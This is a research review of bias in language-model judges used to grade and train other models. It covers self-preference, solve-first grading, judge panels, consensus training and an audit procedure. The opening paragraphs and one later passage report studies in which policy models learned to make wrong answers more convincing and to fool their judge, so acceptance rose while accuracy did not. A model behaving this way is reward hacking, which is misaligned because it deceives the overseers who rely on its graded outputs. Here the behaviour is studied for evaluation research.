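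Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, varied solve-first grading directly. A Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning when it answered, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers that the judge could reward. With an ordinary judge, the model learned to make its mistakes more convincing, and the share of answers accepted rose from 72% to 94% over two rounds while accuracy stayed flat.

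When the judge instead solved each problem without seeing the candidate and accepted only matching answers, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audits, but accuracy still didn't improve. This judge could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, so the answers it graded against were nearly always right. In a related test on code, without training, the smallest judge did slightly worse when it answered first because most of its own solutions were wrong.

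Zhou measured correctness but not variety. The solve-first reward also depended only on the final number, so it gave no method or style an advantage. A judge that compares a whole essay with its own could behave differently.

The table compares the experiments on the points that matter for the causal claim.

| Study | Varied the judge? | Varied solving first? | Measured variety? | Training rounds |
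|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | None |
| Karouzos and colleagues | No | No | Yes | One sequence of stages |
| Ho and colleagues | No judge | No | Yes | Two |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | No | No | Average style only | One run, two passes |
| Yue and Vance | Yes | In part | Only which questions models refuse | One |
| Zhou | Yes | Yes | No | Two to five |

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

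The experiment would train four copies of one policy model on the same prompts for at least five rounds. The same frozen judge would grade all four copies, but its prompt would include the judge's own answer for the first, another model's answer for the second, a verified answer for the third, and no answer for the fourth. Half the training prompts would have one right answer but several good methods. The other half would be open-ended requests, such as the Hawaii blog post, for which a well-rated human answer would have to replace the verified one.

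For a fair comparison, the instructions must describe every reference in the same words, because a judge told that a reference is "always correct" will defer to it more. The other model's answers should be as accurate as the judge's, or a difference in correctness will look like an effect of authorship. The judge should also accept about the same share of answers in all four conditions, since Yue and Vance found that strictness changes what a model learns. The experimenters should record how often the judge gives a whole group the same grade, one of the statistics in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), because such a group gives GRPO no training signal.

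Two more copies would serve as controls. One would receive random grades, because chance alone can remove rare kinds of text when models repeatedly learn from finite samples, as *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows. *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025) also used a random filter as a control. On prompts that have a final answer, a program would grade the other copy by checking only that answer. Each round should also treat old data the same way in every condition, because *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that replacing old data with new model text speeds up collapse, while adding new text to the old data helps prevent it.

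The experiment needs three outcomes, all on new prompts:

- **Accuracy**, from a program or from human raters who don't know which condition produced an answer.
- **Variety**, from the number of methods or ideas among good answers and the share that use the most common one. A labeller outside the training loop should do the counting, and human answers should supply the baseline.
- **Closeness to the judge**, from the similarity between the policy's answers and answers the judge writes separately, minus their similarity to other models' answers. On questions the judge gets wrong, it would also include how often the policy gives the same wrong answer.

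The possible causes predict different results.

| Main cause of the narrowing | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answer | The copy graded against it moves closest to the judge and loses the most variety |
| Any reference answer | Each copy moves about equally far towards the reference its judge saw |
| The judge's existing tastes | All four copies move towards the judge, even without a reference |
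| The training objective | The copy graded by the program narrows as much as the others |
| Chance | The copy with random grades narrows as much as the others |

A second version would rebuild the judge from the policy after each round, to test whether the two reinforce each other. Every condition would need several repeats, because results can vary between runs. When Zhou used a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the policy learned to fool the judge in only three of five runs.

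No published study seems to have combined these conditions. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had part of the design. It ran three rounds on 5,000 prompts, with self-grading and with an external reward model, but its self-grading judge simply scored each response. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least for short answers. Yue and Vance's runs took about three hours each on one graphics processor. At that rate, six conditions with five rounds and five repeats would take about 450 hours. Essays would take longer, and people would have to read many of them.

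## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

The best-supported remedy is to check the judge's answer before using it as a reference, but this works only for questions with a checkable answer. On open-ended work, rubrics written by people and panels of different judges reduce self-preference without removing it. A panel can't correct a mistake or a preference that most of its members share, and training judges to agree with one another can shift an accurate judge towards the others' bias.

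| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Verified reference | Agreement with the judge's mistakes | Bias against other good answers |
| Solving first only where one answer is right | Similarity bias on open-ended work | Agreement with the judge's mistakes |
| Several independent references | Answer agreement | Mistakes the references share |
| Rubric by someone else | Self-preference and similarity bias | Leniency in applying the rubric |
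| Judge from another family | Self-preference | The new judge's own mistakes and tastes |
| Panel of judges | Biases that differ between judges | Biases the judges share |
| Disguised authorship | Self-preference based on style | Answer agreement |
| Separate choice on each criterion | Self-preference | Tastes that affect every criterion |
| Alignment with a consensus | Biases that differ between judges | Biases the judges share |
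| Reward for variety | Homogenization | The judge's bias |

### Changing the standard

Krumdick and colleagues found that verified answers from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human-written ones, so the main burden is checking the answers. This takes expert time in a field such as finance, but a program can check many answers in mathematics and code with little effort. If an answer fails the check, the developer can drop the reference, though the judge then has no help on the questions that are hardest for it.

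If a judge writes its own answer first only when a question has one right answer, its own essay won't be in the prompt when it grades essays. RM-R1 does this by sorting questions into reasoning and chat. The sorting adds a step that can go wrong, and many requests don't fit neatly into either group. For example, an explanation of a war's causes contains facts to check, but good explanations can differ in structure and emphasis.

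Several references would broaden the standard. The latent-solver model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose three solvers each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options.

| The judge accepts an answer that matches | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The only reference | 70% | 10% |
| Any of three references | 97% | 27% |
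| At least two of three references | 78% | 3% |

Accepting an answer that matches any of three solvers' answers rejects fewer correct answers than using one solver, but accepts more wrong ones. Requiring two matches reduces both kinds of error, though the improvement is smaller. Either rule triples the amount of solving. The benefit shrinks if the solvers make the same mistakes, so three attempts by one judge are a poor substitute for three different solvers.

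With a rubric, the judge doesn't need its own answer as the standard. Pombal and colleagues compared several ways of grading on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they checked one answer against the criteria. However, judges that saw the same criteria and gave a single overall score did about as well as those that checked each criterion, so some of the benefit may come from grading answers one at a time.

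In the same study, dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference further. But this can also discard correct judgments, because a judge that disagrees with the others may be right. Good rubrics also take a lot of work. HealthBench needed 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 medical conversations.

### Other judges and panels

A judge from another model family can't favour its own answers if none are among the candidates. It still has other preferences, which a policy model can learn. A panel of judges with different preferences is meant to cancel these out.

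When Pombal and colleagues replaced individual judges with a majority vote of five from different families, accuracy stayed the same or improved, and self-preference fell but did not disappear. Including accurate judges mattered more than including a variety of families.

A panel's value depends on how independent its members' errors are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of n judges is worth:

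effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation]

Five small open models, each run with two prompts, served as ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with errors this correlated would be worth less than 1.8 independent judges.

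Leading models from different developers shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another, so using different companies' models did not solve the problem. The errors of leading models and small open ones were much less correlated, at 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small judges were less accurate. On RewardBench, this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety comparisons, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

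Other tests found similar overlap in judges' errors. The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. On a small set of hard items in *STRIVE* (2026), a majority vote of five weaker judges was right 33% of the time, while the best of the five was right 47% of the time.

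Even adding a different kind of judge to a panel may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model. On 82 of the 84 items that Jev got wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of three language models matched Jev's wrong verdict. Adding Jev to their panel never helped significantly. Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the human labels, but the panel's verdicts can't be used to identify which ones.

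A preference that judges share is harder to find than an error they share, because no label marks it as wrong. Suppose nine judges all slightly prefer essays with bulleted lists. Their other preferences differ and partly cancel out in the vote, but the preference for lists remains. The panel would then reward a policy model trained on its verdicts for using lists more consistently than a single, noisier judge would.

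Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared errors and choose a voting rule. A low average correlation isn't enough to show that a majority vote is reliable, because errors concentrated in a few judges can make the vote less reliable even as the correlation falls. The benefit of choosing a rule this way is still uncertain, since their method chose an ordinary majority vote on all eight new datasets.

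### Disguising who wrote an answer

If judges favour their own answers because they recognise the style, changing the style should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's, with the two answers shown in both orders.

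The researchers had another model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise their own answers and less likely to prefer those answers when they were wrong. When their own answer was wrong, four judges with published figures correctly chose the rival's answer more often, by 3 to 7 percentage points. Mistral Small's rate rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. Human raters found the edited explanations as good as the originals.

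Recognition and harmful self-preference instead increased under a more thorough disguise, in which each judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers had the judge's style. Mahbub and Feng suggest that when the answers no longer differ in style, judges choose the one they agree with. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's explanation. The human check covered only the synonym changes, so it can't rule this out.

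Another test paired the rival's correct option with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose that option, even though they had originally chosen a different one. This suggests that style and agreement both matter, and that changing the wording addresses only style.

The synonym method needs an extra model call for each answer. It raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. The test may also overstate how much self-preference there is to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same design, two of three judges preferred other models' wrong answers to their own, while the third, Llama 4 Scout, favoured its own by 6.5 points.

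Disguising the candidates is a limited remedy in solve-first grading. Rewording a candidate doesn't change its conclusion, and the judge still has its own conclusion in the prompt to compare it with.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Yang and colleagues tried to keep the judge's overall impression from deciding the verdict. Their judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on most of the five wins overall. A familiar layout might make an answer seem better overall, but it should matter less when the judge compares only accuracy.

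They tested four judges with a strong bias towards their own answers and reported an average reduction of 31.5%. Much of this came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three judges' bias must have fallen by only 10–19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking the judges to reason before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

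The judges still identified clearly better answers about as well as before. The method needs no retraining, but making five choices takes more computation than making one. Its effect on similarity bias is uncertain because Yang and colleagues' measure can't fully separate self-preference from a judge's general tastes.

### Training judges towards a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's own answer for almost the opposite purpose from solve-first grading. Its method, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, compares each candidate with the answer the judge would have written, to adjust for any preference for answers that resemble the judge's own.

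UDA starts with Elo ratings, which chess players use. After a judge compares models i and j, the ordinary update for model i is

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison affects the ratings. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the win or loss with a value between 0 and 1. The network's inputs describe how similar the two candidates are to each other and to the judge's own answer. It is trained, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings.

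Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 verdicts by ten judges, then tested it on 100 new prompts that people had also judged.

| Method | Disagreement between judges, in rating points | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |

Without the judge's own answer as an input, UDA made the judges agree slightly more with each other but less with people than they did with no correction. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus". The correlations cover only ten rated models, so their exact values are uncertain, but they show that judges can agree more with each other while becoming less accurate.

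The plain average of the ten judges' ordinary ratings correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings, compared with 0.81 for UDA. A team that can run all ten judges on every comparison may therefore do better by averaging their ratings. UDA's advantage is that, once trained, it can correct a single judge without running the others.

The method rewards conformity because its training target is the other judges' average. The argument for this target uses a simplified model in which alignment moves each judge's bias part of the way towards the group's average bias. In the table's invented examples, each judge moves halfway.

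| Judges' biases before | Average | Judges' biases after |
|---|---|---|
| +60, 0, −60 | 0 | +30, 0, −30 |
| +60, +60, 0 | +40 | +50, +50, +20 |

In the first row, the biases point in different directions and the total falls by half. In the second row, the total stays at 120, and the previously unbiased judge becomes biased. Zhang and colleagues prove only that the total won't rise, and they acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

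UDA was tested on rankings of models, not as a source of rewards. If a developer used it to train a policy model, the only judge that scores an unusual kind of essay highly might learn to score that kind as the other judges do. The panel would then lose some of the disagreement that could have kept the policy model's outputs varied.

### Paying for variety

A reward for variety can limit homogenization without making the judge less biased. In the earlier two-style example, a bonus of 0.2β in every round eventually gives style A nearly all the travel articles. Suppose the trainer also subtracts β times a style's current share from the reward of every article in that style. The drift stops when style A's penalty is 0.2β larger than style B's, with A at 60% of the articles and B at 40%. With half the penalty, the split settles at 70% and 30%.

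This calculation assumes that the trainer can recognise a style reliably. The failed reward for variety in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* suggests that this is hard. *DIVE* preserved more variety than ordinary self-improvement by changing how the model learned from its own outputs, so it doesn't show that a reward for variety would work with a biased judge.

Rewarding rarity can also reduce accuracy, because it rewards unusual mistakes too. A developer can limit this by giving the rarity reward only to answers that pass a correctness check or that people rate as good.

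### How many true labels a judge can replace

A team that only needs a model's average score can correct that average without removing the judge's bias. It collects the judge's verdicts on a large set of answers and true labels for a small random sample. On the sample, the team subtracts each verdict from its true label and averages the differences to estimate how far off the judge is. It then adds that estimate to the judge's average on the large set. This works whatever caused the bias, but it doesn't correct the individual grades, which training uses.

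Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove how much labelling this can save. For right-or-wrong scores, the judge's verdicts can multiply the value of each true label by at most

1 / (1 − correlation²)

where the correlation is between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers are, the squared correlation can't exceed one half. The true labels then count at most double. A team that would have needed 1,000 labels still needs at least 500, however many verdicts it collects.

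The saving is often much smaller. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are right 80% of the time, but their squared correlation with the true labels is only 0.11, so the team would still need about 890 of the 1,000 labels.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that a right-or-wrong judge more than doubled the value of true labels only when a leading model assessed a much weaker one. The maximum saving is also larger when judging is easier than answering. For example, it rises from a factor of two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model.

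### An audit for one task

No remedy works equally well for every judge and task, so a team should test remedies on its own. It could start with 200 questions that have trusted answers, plus a random sample of the policy model's real answers to them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can change with the system it assesses, so public benchmark figures are a poor substitute for this test.

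During the audit, the judge's verdicts should not affect training, and the judge should receive each answer in full. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the latent-solver model, at first gave their judge only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, which made the judge appear unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

1. **Split the questions.** The judge answers each question in a separate run, without seeing any candidates. The team sorts the questions into those it solves and those it fails, and counts unfinished answers as failures.
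2. **Grade twice.** The judge grades every candidate with and without its own answer in the prompt. The instructions should otherwise be as similar as possible.
3. **Compare wrong answers.** On the questions it failed, the team compares how often the judge accepts three kinds of wrong answer: a fresh attempt of its own that repeats its mistake, another model's answer with the same mistake, and another model's answer with a different mistake. A higher rate for the first kind than the second suggests self-preference. A higher rate for the second than the third suggests answer agreement.
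4. **Count rejected dissent.** The team measures how often the judge rejects correct answers that reach a different conclusion from its own or use a different method. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, but they also rejected some correct mathematics with unusual notation or derivations.

The table shows an invented result for 200 questions, each with one correct and one wrong candidate.

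| Questions | Wrong answers accepted, without own answer | Wrong answers accepted, with own answer | Correct answers rejected, without own answer | Correct answers rejected, with own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solves (120) | 36 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Judge fails (80) | 44 | 16 | 14 | 52 |
| **All (200)** | **80** | **20** | **20** | **60** |

When the judge solves the problem first and grades against its own answer, it accepts wrong answers 30 percentage points less often but rejects correct ones 20 points more often. This reduces total grading errors if half the policy model's answers are correct. The two effects balance when 60% are correct (0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30), and above that, solving first makes grading worse. The team should repeat the audit as the policy model improves.

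A team should stop using solve-first grading for a task if the method doesn't reduce total errors at the policy model's current accuracy. It should also stop if the judge's own answer matches wrong candidates at least as often as that answer is correct, because grading candidates by whether they match it is then no better than chance.

The team should stop if grading against its own answer clearly makes the judge reject more correct answers that use a different method, even if total errors fall, because training on those grades could remove that method. Small differences may be due to chance, since with 80 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

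For essays and other open-ended work, human ratings have to replace the trusted answers. The team can take essays that people rated equally and compare the judge's marks for those similar to its own essay with its marks for the rest. If adding the judge's essay to the prompt widens the gap between the two groups, the team should leave that essay out.
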